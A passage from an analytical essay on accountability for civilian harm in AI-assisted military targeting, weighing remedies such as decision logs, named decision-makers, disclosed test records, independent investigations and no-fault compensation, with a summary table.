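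Crootof blames the institution, and her view fits the reported facts better than a simple choice between blaming humans and blaming AI. "Human error" could mean the last reviewer, who may have seen nothing suspicious. The disconnected databases, the staff cuts and the pace of the opening assault all resulted from decisions made by people above that reviewer. If the Pentagon's report names only junior staff, Elish's term "moral crumple zone" would apply.

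### Which remedy closes which gap?

Logs would help fill gaps in the evidence about what people knew and controlled. A useful log would record what the software recommended, how old its data were, which warnings appeared, and how long the reviewer looked. At the bridge, it would show whether the corporal had the warning on his screen. For Lavender, it could confirm or disprove the claim that reviews took 20 seconds. But records can prevent harm only if someone reads them. The analyst's note about Minab, for example, needed to reach the people building the target list.

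Naming the decision-makers would make it harder for responsibility to get lost among many people. One person could sign for the age and quality of the data, another for the decision to field the software, and another for the attack. Each would need the time, information and authority to refuse. Without these, the signers would only be people chosen in advance to take the blame for failures they could not prevent. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* also stresses that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation, which takes training as well as authority.

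Test records would give commanders information they lack about a machine. The officer should get the figure for muddy ambulances, preferably on the first page. She could then keep the drone on the ground after rain, and would have no excuse if she didn't. The developer would have proof of what it disclosed, and the ministry would find it harder to blame the officer or the developer for a figure that its own official had removed.

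Investigations turn a state's formal responsibility into actual consequences. Investigators need a deadline, access to the logs and some independence from the command they are investigating, and the government should have to publish the findings with only genuine secrets removed. The Senate committee's threat to Hegseth's travel money is a crude way to enforce a deadline, but the normal process had produced nothing public. If an investigation finds nobody at fault, only something like Crootof's war torts would guarantee that the victims receive anything.

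| Remedy | Gap it would close | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | What people saw and could have stopped | Nobody reads them, or systems don't share them |
| Named decision-makers | Responsibility lost among many people | The named person has no real power to refuse |
| Test records | What commanders knew about likely errors | A summary leaves out the bad figures |
| Investigations | Whether the state answers for the harm | The government delays or hides the findings |
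| Compensation without fault | Harm for which nobody is to blame | The state refuses to pay, or treats payment as a running cost |

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results of an operation. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. Palantir introduced its check for outdated intelligence after the school was destroyed, but a buyer could have required it in the original contract.
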